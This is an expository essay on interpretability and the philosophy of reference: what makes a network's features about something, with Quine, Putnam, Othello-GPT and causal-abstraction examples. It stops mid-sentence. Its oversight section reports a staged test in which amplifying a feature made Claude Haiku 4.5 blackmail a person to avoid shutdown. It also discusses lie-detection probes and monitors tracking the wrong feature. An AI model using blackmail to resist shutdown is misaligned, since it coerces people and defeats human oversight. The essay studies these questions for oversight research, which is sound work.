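# What Fixes the Reference of an AI's Internal Representations

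## What it means for a network's internal state to be about something

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what AI systems do, often describe patterns of activations as being about something. They might say that one pattern represents a bridge and another represents a lie or a goal. Such a description assigns the pattern a *referent*, the object, property or condition in the world that it is about. Usually it also assigns the pattern a *content*, which is what the pattern represents the world as being, and which can be accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers have long asked what gives thoughts and words their referents. The same question matters in practice for neural networks, because an engineer can measure every activation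 in a network and still have several candidates for what one of them is about.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. That May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues broke the model's activations down into millions of features and labeled one "Golden Gate Bridge" (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). A *feature* is a pattern of activation that researchers treat as one unit of representation, often a direction in the space of a layer's possible states. If a layer holds D numbers, its state at any moment is a point in a D-dimensional space, and the further that point lies along that direction, the more active the feature is.

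To find the directions, the team trained a second network, with only two layers, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list of activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Here each d is a direction, each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength of the features, so almost all of the strengths are zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody specified in advance that a feature should represent bridges. People labeled the features after training by looking at which inputs activated them.

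Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but they now have other methods too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys sparse autoencoders alongside newer, related methods that follow features across a network's layers, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activations directly into sentences. These sentences, like two-word labels, need something to make them true.

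The experiments, republished in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), give the bridge label considerable support. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations fell on references to the bridge. The feature also responded to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had seen only text. It was more active than any other feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The team then tried an *intervention*, which means changing an internal activation to see what changes downstream. When the team held the feature at ten times its highest natural value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

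The label fits less well when the feature is weakly active, because it then responds to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic's own scoring rates the bridge as irrelevant to the median text that activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to mean little, and they noted that strong ones have the most effect on behavior. That is a fair defense of the label as a summary of strong activations, but it does not establish what the feature is about, even when it is strongly active.

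The feature could be about at least four things: the bridge itself, pictures and mentions of the bridge in the model's input, a string of words, or a kind of context in which tokens like "San" and "Francisco" are likely to come next. The Greek text and the photographs count against the English string alone, but someone who favors that answer can widen it to include names in other languages and then pictures, which turns it into the answer about mentions and pictures. The other three answers are harder to separate. Sonnet encounters the bridge only through text and images, so the bridge is a topic exactly when there is a mention or a picture of it. Amplifying the feature makes the model talk about the bridge, but we would also expect this if the feature's function were to make bridge-related tokens more likely.

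### Why a correlation is not enough

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal encoding of the input, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend that usage as good engineering vocabulary. It becomes a problem when someone draws conclusions about what the encoding stands for. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain how permissive a purely informational notion of representation is. Under that notion, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The paper also describes a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell's firing correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of visual texture. If correlation were enough for representation, the cell would represent all three at once.

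Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three stricter conditions from views that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and turns them into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

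For information, the test is a *probe*: a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. They give it activations together with the right answers, say whether the subject of each sentence is singular or plural, and then check it on sentences it has not seen. Success there has a precise meaning. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

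I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with a low enough loss therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information.

The probe cannot show that the network uses the information. Harding's test for use is an intervention that reduces the information about Z while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using the information. In practice, reducing the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read it, so Harding asks that it shrink for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Leaving the rest unchanged is also hard because the same activations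 carry information about many properties, and an attempt to erase information about one may damage information about another.

Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* a case in which a feature correlated with a color but the model did not use it to name that color. They asked a model for the color of grass and found two features in similar middle layers that were both active on the same token. The texts that most activated them were alike, and so were the output words they favored, nearly all related to green. Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing Feature A changed nothing. The team then found that Feature A connects to features for hexadecimal color codes, the notation used on web pages. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.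 The model does use Feature A, but for a different task, which is why Harding defines use relative to a task. The case also shows that labels can hide such differences, since the usual evidence would have led anyone to label both features "green".

The condition about misrepresentation is needed because carrying information does not by itself make a state capable of being wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes, who reaches left for a cup on the right. Because the flip is regular, the person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone's, yet it is natural to say that those states get the cup's location wrong. On Harding's account, a state misrepresents when it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property it lacks.

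Another feature in Sonnet responds to misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that forcing this feature to three times its maximum activation on faultless code made the model invent an error message. Forcing it strongly negative on faulty code made the model give the output that the program would have produced without the bug. If the feature means "there is an error in this code", both interventions made it misrepresent the code.

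Whether a state is in error depends on its content, so the possibility of error cannot tell us what the content is. If the feature means "an error message comes next", for example, then the forced activation on faultless code was accurate, because an error message did come next. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly treats possible misrepresentation more as a standard that a theory of content must meet than as a principle for working out the content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not use this requirement and instead proposes four conditions based on information and its role in robust behavior. He also denies that representation has to be tied to success. A traveler who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Harding calls her three conditions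 building blocks of a theory, not a definition. They are good at ruling out states that merely correlate with something, but they do much less to settle whether a state is about the bridge or mentions of the bridge, because a state can carry information about both and a single intervention can disturb both.

### Four separate questions

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together questions that can have different answers.

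Harding's conditions most directly address whether a state represents anything at all. Yetman argues that representations, rather than memorization and table look-up, drive some of the behavior of large language models. He stays neutral on whether these representations are about text or the wider world.

The remaining question is *what the state represents*. It helps to distinguish the thing that does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle, from the thing represented, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both, so a curve detector inside a network and a curve in a picture can each be called a feature. From here on, "feature" always means the thing inside the network.

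*What the system's output words refer to* is a separate question. When Sonnet writes "Golden Gate Bridge", the words may well refer to the bridge just because they do in English. The words on a road sign refer in the same way, and the sign has no internal states. Harding cites an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models' words refer because the tasks they perform make them members of the right sort of linguistic community. Even if that is correct, a feature in the middle of the network might still be about only a pattern in text.

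Finally, there is the question of how we could find out what an internal state is about, which probes and interventions help answer. A successful probe can be excellent evidence for a claim about content without being what makes the claim true, just as a rash helps a doctor recognize measles but the virus is what makes the illness measles.

### What makes a reading true, and whether anything does

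Chalmers distinguishes semantics, which describes what content a state or sign has, from *metasemantics*, which explains what makes it have that content. For example, it is a semantic claim that the sign "+" means addition, and a metasemantic claim that it does so because of how a community uses it. Similarly, "This feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge" is a semantic claim, and a metasemantic theory has to explain what makes the feature represent the bridge.

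Many theories explain what an internal state is about in terms of information, use, or both. On causal accounts, a state is about what causes it or what it carries information about. These accounts have to explain why a state that dim light sometimes triggers in error does not mean everything that triggers it (the disjunction problem), and which link in the causal chain from object to input the state is about (the distance problem). In teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on the function that a selection or learning process gave it. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation of it assigns. Working out those attitudes from facts described without any mention of beliefs, desires or meanings is known as radical interpretation. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough alone. Information suits perception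 but has trouble with abstract concepts like democracy, while use handles those better but often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has.

An internal state may seem to have several possible contents for either of two reasons. *Underdetermination* means that the evidence does not settle which reading is right, though there may be a fact of the matter. *Indeterminacy* means that there is no such fact. The two green features were at first a case of underdetermination, because the usual descriptions did not distinguish them. One more experiment then showed a difference in what they do.

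More experiments on a network will not always reveal what its internal states are about, even when their content is determinate. Chalmers recalls Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks exactly like water and which people there call "water". Two networks could have identical weights even though one was trained here and the other on Twin Earth. No measurement of activations could distinguish them. Yet if content depends on a system's environment, as the most popular theories hold, one has a state about water and the other has a state about XYZ.

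An argument from rival readings to the conclusion that there is no fact of the matter always depends on a metasemantic theory, that is, a premise about what could fix content. If only behavior can fix content, then no fact decides between two readings that fit all possible behavior. But someone who thinks training history matters too can accept that both readings fit and still look to that history for a fact that decides between them.

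### Why it matters for oversight

People who oversee AI systems would like to read a model's internal states to catch trouble that doesn't show in its outputs. Williams and colleagues describe a plan for detecting lies by reading what a model takes to be true from its internal states and comparing that with what it says. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for this in 2023 and described the result as extracting a model's internal belief. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes and found that they often picked up on features that correlated with truth in the training sentences but did not generalize well to other material. A probe could therefore be accurate on its training sentences and still be a poor basis for a lie detector. Marks and Tegmark later used better datasets and also intervened on the models. Pushing activations along the direction they had found made models treat false statements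 as true, and true statements as false. This is much stronger evidence that the models use the state, but it doesn't settle whether the state tracks truth or something that correlates with it, such as what most people would accept.

Goals are also hard to identify from active concepts alone. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans", and that representing a disaster as having happened is very different from aiming at one. Templeton and colleagues likewise warn against reading too much into Sonnet's features for deception, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

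Goel and colleagues found the same distinction when they looked for features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the features in a staged scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and finds material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognizes the setup as a test and refuses to take part. Several candidate features had similar descriptions, but only one led the model to blackmail when amplified. The others connected to features for merely discussing desperation. A monitor attached to one of those could raise a false alarm over a conversation about a desperate character in a novel, and it would be tracking the wrong feature if the model itself began to act desperately.

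## Why different referents can fit the same behavior

Philosophers noticed that different referents can fit the same behavior long before anyone could measure a feature. Their standard example comes from *Word and Object* (1960), in which W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who meets speakers of a completely unknown language and has no dictionary or interpreter. The linguist can observe only what the speakers say and what is happening around them when they say it. Quine asks how much this evidence can settle about what their words refer to.

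### Quine's rabbit

*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a linguist who hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and, already knowing the words for yes and no, tests the guess. When the linguist points at a rabbit of another color and asks "Gavagai?", the speaker says yes. When the linguist points at an owl, the speaker says no. Enough trials like these will show which situations make speakers agree or disagree with the sentence.

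Suppose a colleague runs the same trials but writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", meaning a part, such as an ear, that is still attached to the rest of the rabbit. Another colleague writes "Lo, a rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life. No trial counts against either translation, because wherever there is a rabbit there is an attached part of one and a current stage of one, and vice versa. The translations differ in what they take "gavagai" to refer to, but they predict the same answers.

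Quine argues that asking about sameness can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". The linguist might point at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. A yes seems to favor "rabbit", since an ear and a foot are different parts of one rabbit. But the linguist also had to translate the words for "is the same as". If they really mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the colleague who wrote "rabbit part" would also expect a yes. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a translator can always save the odd translation by adjusting another dictionary entry. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarizes Quine as claiming that switching between rabbits, parts and stages makes no significant difference to which sentences count as true.

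In practice the linguist will translate the word as "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage according to which the linguist follows an unspoken maxim that short expressions probably refer to enduring things that move as a whole. Quine thought the maxim was useful but had no objective basis.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, but the trials alone do not establish this. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never fully settles any theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because it remains unsettled even given the whole truth about nature. But he also held that the only natural facts relevant to meaning are facts about how people are disposed to speak. Chalmers points out that David Lewis later had the interpreter start from all the physical facts about a person,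 not just behavior.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Quine's alternative referents depend on a close tie between a rabbit and its parts. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam showed that alternative referents can be as unrelated as cats and cherries.

Take a collection of objects, called the domain, and an assignment I. It gives each name an object to refer to and each predicate a set of objects that it applies to (the predicate's extension). A permutation p shuffles the domain, sending every object to some object and never sending two objects to the same one. We can use it to build a new assignment J:

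J(a) = p(I(a)) for each name a

J(F) = {p(x) : x is in I(F)} for each predicate F

Each name now refers to the object that p maps its old referent to, and each predicate now applies to the objects that p maps its old ones to.

Suppose the domain contains only Rosie the rabbit, Otto the owl and Tess the tortoise, and the only predicate is "has fur", which applies only to the rabbit. Let p map the rabbit to the owl, the owl to the tortoise and the tortoise to the rabbit. If we reinterpret each name and the predicate using p, "Rosie" refers to the owl, "Otto" to the tortoise and "Tess" to the rabbit, and "has fur" applies only to the owl.

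| Sentence | Condition on the usual assignment | Condition on the permuted assignment | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rosie has fur" | The rabbit is in {rabbit} | The owl is in {owl} | True |
| "Otto has fur" | The owl is in {rabbit} | The tortoise is in {owl} | False |
| "Tess has fur" | The tortoise is in {rabbit} | The rabbit is in {owl} | False |

This works for any domain. "Fa" is true on J exactly when p(I(a)) is in J(F). Since p never sends two objects to the same object, this holds exactly when I(a) is in I(F), which is when "Fa" is true on I. Relations work the same way, with pairs instead of single objects. The truth of a sentence with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so it cannot change. "Everything has fur" keeps its truth value because p reaches every object, so the shuffled extension covers the whole domain exactly when the original does.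 Three objects have six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place, so even this tiny language has five alternatives to the usual assignment.

The changes in reference have to be coordinated. If "Rosie" referred to the owl while "has fur" still applied to the rabbit, "Rosie has fur" would become false. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, doubt that anyone could construct an example that preserves truth values by changing the reference of just one word. Interpretability researchers usually label features one at a time, but a permuted label for a single feature will fit only if the labels for the states it interacts with change too.

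A natural objection is that meaning involves more than actual truth. "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" are both true, but they would be true in different circumstances. Putnam therefore extended the argument to possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. For each world w, we choose a permutation p_w of the things that exist there and apply it to the names' referents and the predicates' extensions at w. The reasoning above then holds in each world, so every sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as before.

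Putnam's own example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" by means of two invented predicates, "cat*" and "mat*":

- In worlds where some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat*" applies to cherries and "mat*" to trees.
- In worlds where some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on any tree, "cat*" applies to cats and "mat*" to mats.
- In all other worlds, "cat*" applies to cherries and "mat*" to quarks.

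"A cat* is on a mat*" is true in every world where some cat is on some mat, and false in all others because no cherry is ever on a quark. It therefore has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every world. Yet in our world, where some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, "cat*" applies to cherries.

The names and predicates in the argument could be a network's internal states instead of words. Reassigning the referents of those states doesn't change the weights, so the network still gives the same output for every input. Each combination of states is also accurate in the same circumstances as before. If we explain a correct answer by pointing to an accurate internal state, we can give the same explanation under the permuted assignment.

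A permutation leaves every relation among the internal states unchanged, so those relations alone cannot determine what the states refer to. This conflicts with a claim in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue there that meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another. What matters about "postage stamp", for example, is its connection with payment, letters and delivery. They add that having the appropriate relationships allows one to determine what a concept refers to. The permutation result contradicts that addition, but it doesn't undermine their main thesis that language models can have meanings without reference, since they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

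### One network, four boards

Some rival referents are quite ordinary, unlike the strangely defined ones in the example of cherries and quarks, and a small neural network illustrates this. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color.

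*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network received only sequences of moves, with no information about the game or its rules. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every tile except the four in the center, which have discs on them from the start. To the network, a token is just an entry in a list. A4 is the fourth and H6 is the 58th, and nothing in the input shows that tile C4 is directly below B4.

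After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, the network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white from the network's activations. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, against about 26% for an untrained network. The team also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one tile. Checked against the altered board, the network's new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. These results are good evidence that the network keeps track of a board, but they leave open which board it is.

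Four of a square's eight symmetries preserve Othello's starting position, including the colors: the identity (which moves nothing), the half-turn, and the reflections in the two diagonals. In the paper's notation, letters name rows and numbers name columns, so the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. The half-turn swaps the two black discs with each other and does the same to the two white discs. Reflection in the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps only the white discs, and reflection in the diagonal from A8 to H1 swaps only the black ones. The other four symmetries, the quarter-turns and the left-right and top-bottom reflections, put black discs where white ones should be.

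The rules depend only on which tiles are neighbors and which lie in a straight line, and a symmetry preserves both. If a move is legal, the corresponding move on the turned board is also legal and traps the corresponding discs. Since the symmetry leaves the starting position unchanged, applying it to every move of a legal game produces another legal game.

We can check this with Black's opening move at C5. The other legal openings are D6, E3 and F4.

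| Symmetry | Where C5 goes | Disc that Black traps |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | C5 | D5, between C5 and E5 |
| Half-turn | F4 | E4, between F4 and D4 |
| Reflection in the A1–H8 diagonal | E3 | E4, between E3 and E5 |
| Reflection in the A8–H1 diagonal | D6 | D5, between D6 and D4 |

An internal state we would normally label "black disc on C5" can therefore be about a black disc on C5, F4, E3 or D6, as long as we rotate or reflect the rest of the board to match. Probe accuracy gives no reason to prefer one reading, because if we rename the C5 probe "F4", rename the others to match, and score them all against boards rotated by a half-turn, they will be exactly as accurate as before. The alternative readings are also natural ways to name the squares. The half-turn gives the names that a player on the other side of the table would use, and the reflection in the A1–H8 diagonal amounts to using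 letters for columns and numbers for rows.

The rival readings here are about rotated copies of the board, on which "black" still means black. If we used Putnam's construction with a single board, "black" would have to apply to whatever the rotation maps the black discs to. In both versions, "next to" and "in line with" keep their usual meanings, because rotating the board doesn't change which tiles are neighbors or which are in line.

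Almost none of the roughly 10⁸⁹ other permutations of the 64 tiles has this property. Suppose we swap A1 with E3 and leave the other tiles alone. To keep every sentence true, "next to" must hold between A1 and E4, which is halfway across the board, but not between A1 and its actual neighbor A2. A rule against such contrived relations would rule out nearly all the rival readings but leave the four symmetric ones.

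Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same task and concluded that a model can identify the right positions on a board from transcripts alone. The symmetries show that this conclusion is too strong. The paper is more exact when it describes the models as learning the layout "up to isomorphism", which allows any relabeling that preserves the layout's structure. Color is a separate matter, and simpler probes do much better when they sort discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

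### What the argument assumes

Putnam's construction shows that fixing the truth value of every sentence in every possible world does not fix what the words refer to. To conclude that nothing fixes reference, we also have to assume that truth, or fit with the evidence, is the only constraint on it.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that the truth of our total theory can't by itself fix what all our words refer to, because almost any world contains enough objects to make almost any theory true on some assignment of referents. It's tempting to think it could, because a description can fix the referent of a single name. If a detective thinks that one person committed a series of murders and calls that person "Jack the Ripper", the name refers to whoever committed them, if anyone did. But this works because the words in the description already refer to something, and no such words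 remain when the whole language is interpreted at once. Lewis infers that there must be a further constraint. Putnam would dismiss any such constraint as more theory to reinterpret, but Lewis answers that an assignment has to conform to the constraint itself, which is more than making a description of the constraint true.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a case that makes it hard to believe that truth is the only constraint on reference. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If truth alone fixed reference, Luke's word "Peano" would refer to Gödel, since that would make his belief true. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he seems to be saying something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this to Luke having got the word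 from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. They add that a language model's training text has a similar history, so the model receives more than bare strings of symbols.

Even if internal states can inherit referents from words in this way, history may help more in some cases than in others. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games between human players. Those transcripts come from games in which people placed particular discs on particular tiles, which could favor the usual reading over the turned ones. The generated transcripts come only from a program that sampled legal games. Nobody placed any discs, and it is not obvious that the program's list of tiles describes one board rather than its half-turned copy.

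### Three kinds of rival

Rival assignments of referents can arise from Putnam's shuffles, from two properties that went together throughout training, or from a causal chain with several links that a state could be about. Distinguishing these sources matters because different evidence bears on each.

Permuted assignments change many referents at once, and the changes compensate for one another. These assignments fit the network's behavior on every possible input, so testing it on more inputs cannot rule them out. Defenders of Quine's rabbit-parts translation similarly answer each new question by reinterpreting another word.

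When two properties merely coincided in training, a new test can separate them. Putnam (1973) mentions the stock example of "creature with a kidney" and "creature with a heart", which apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. If a network were trained only on such animals, we could test it on one that had a heart and no kidneys. Similarly, an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level might be seeking the coin or the right-hand end, and we could test which by moving the coin. Li and colleagues ran such a test by removing from the training data every game that opened at C5, a quarter of the possible games. In training, "legal" then coincided with "legal in a game that did not open at C5". The test games still included C5 openings, yet the network's first choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it was not relying on the narrower property. Such a test shows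 how a network behaves once two properties separate, but one can still dispute what its states were about before then.

Possible referents are harder to tell apart when they belong to the same causal chain. In a championship game, a player places a disc on C5, a website records the move, the token for C5 enters the transcript, and the network's activations change. A state that marks C5 as occupied could be about the disc or about the earlier appearance of the token. If the website records the wrong tile, the state is accurate about the transcript but inaccurate about the board. The network receives the same tokens and does the same thing whichever reading is right, so we cannot tell from its behavior whether it has made a mistake. The Golden Gate Bridge feature raises the same problem. Becoming active in response to a photograph of a convincing replica would be an error if the feature is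 about the bridge, but not if it is about pictures that look like the bridge.

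## Whether looking inside the network removes the rival readings

Quine's linguist can only watch and listen, but interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and change any activation they like. This access might settle what behavior leaves open, because two networks that give the same answers may work them out differently, and an intervention can reveal the difference, as it did for the two green features. Researchers have mostly used it to study a narrower question than reference, which is what computation a network performs, and even that has proved hard to settle.

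### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square with a smiling and a frowning face. It is no if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes match (call the result S), checks whether the faces match (F), and answers yes if S and F are the same.

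An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. This definition requires a *state map*, a function that specifies which activations correspond to which variables.

Here is part of a small network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues describe. Each shape or face enters as a 0 or a 1, and two units in the first layer compare the shapes x₁ and x₂:

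h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 when the shapes match, and exactly one is 1 when they differ. The state map can therefore assign S the value "match" when h₁ equals h₂ and "differ" otherwise. Two more units do the same for the faces, and later layers compare the two results.

To test the map, we first run the network on two diamonds and two smiling faces, and it outputs yes. Then we run it on a diamond, a square and two smiling faces, record h₁ and h₂, and copy those values into the first run. In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing S from "match" to "differ" while F stays at "match", so the output should become no. If the network's output also changes to no, the map passes the trial. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention and score a state map by its *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives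 the same output as the algorithm.

Trained networks spread information over many neurons and rarely store each variable in its own pair of units, so researchers usually let the state map transform a layer's activations before they look for the variables. In one network that Geiger and colleagues cite, trained on the matching task, no grouping of neurons corresponded to the algorithm, but rotating the activation space revealed it.

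### Thousands of readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check a huge number of possible explanations one by one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute even this function, including "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

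The team found 85 circuits, parts of the network that gave the right answer every time with everything else removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and required the gates to agree with the network's computation from one layer to the next. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500.

One neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or", but if we count only those above 1.5, it computes "and". Our readings of the neurons after it have to fit the threshold we choose, but often more than one threshold can be made to work.

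Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tried two algorithms and found 159 state maps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, after discarding maps that others already covered. Both algorithms had perfect maps. The interventions therefore did not show which algorithm the network was running or where.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal state maps rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. When the team trained networks to compute several logic gates in parallel, the number of readings fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no significant change up to six. The initial drop is what we'd expect if a network with more to do has less spare capacity.

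These were toy networks, but the problem does not seem to disappear with size. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on pretrained language models from three families answering questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

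Some of this variety is harmless. A network can have several pathways that do the same job, and then two circuits that each suffice for that job are both really there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence of this in the language model Llama-2 7B, where several circuits write the answer at the same time. Redundancy could explain why the XOR network had 85 circuits, but not why each circuit had hundreds of readings, because those readings assign different jobs to the same neurons.

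### When any network matches any algorithm

A stronger result comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if the state map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
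- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem's assumptions are mild, and it holds for a fairly simple reason. Since the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can work like an enormous lookup table. After a swap, it can recover which inputs were involved, look up what the algorithm would output, and select activations that make the network produce that output.

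The team showed that this can also happen in practice, using Pythia, a family of open language models. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. A flexible state map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. Such a model preserves information about the names but hasn't learned to use it, so the map must be supplying most of the computation that it appears to find.

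Training did affect how complicated the map had to be. The largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before that point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training puts information about name order into a form that is easy to use. They share the intuition that this favors linear maps, but admit that they cannot justify it formally.

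Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, if we define "running a computation" loosely enough, physical systems meet the definition far too easily. Chalmers had replied that for a system to run a computation, the causal relations among its parts must mirror those in the computation. The theorem shows that this requirement also becomes trivial if we can divide the system into "parts" however we like.

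### Limits on the map

The most popular remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which the theorem does not cover. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (2026) that linear maps can also find algorithms that a network does not run. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add one neuron that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections.

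To put numbers on their example, suppose the model's state has two coordinates, one for gender and one for grammatical number, and the model writes "are" when the number coordinate is above 0. "The man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5), so the model writes "is" for both. An interchange intervention along the diagonal halfway between the two axes replaces the man's position on that diagonal with the woman's. This shifts the man's state by (1, 1), to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The result makes it look as if the model uses the woman's gender to make the verb plural, although the gender coordinate has no effect on the verb.

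The team found this kind of false match in real models, including one that could easily have misled researchers. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99% of the time, and the hypothesis that it might store whether to carry a one came from an established benchmark. Rotations could not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could, and swapping the variable changed the tens digit as expected. However, deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but more likely it was not using those dimensions to carry. Researchers should therefore keep testing even after a perfect score on interchange interventions, because further experiments can expose a false match.

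Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. When a more complicated map fits better, we also have to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and nobody has a principled way to do this.

Geiger and colleagues offer what seems to me the most promising reply, though it gives up something.

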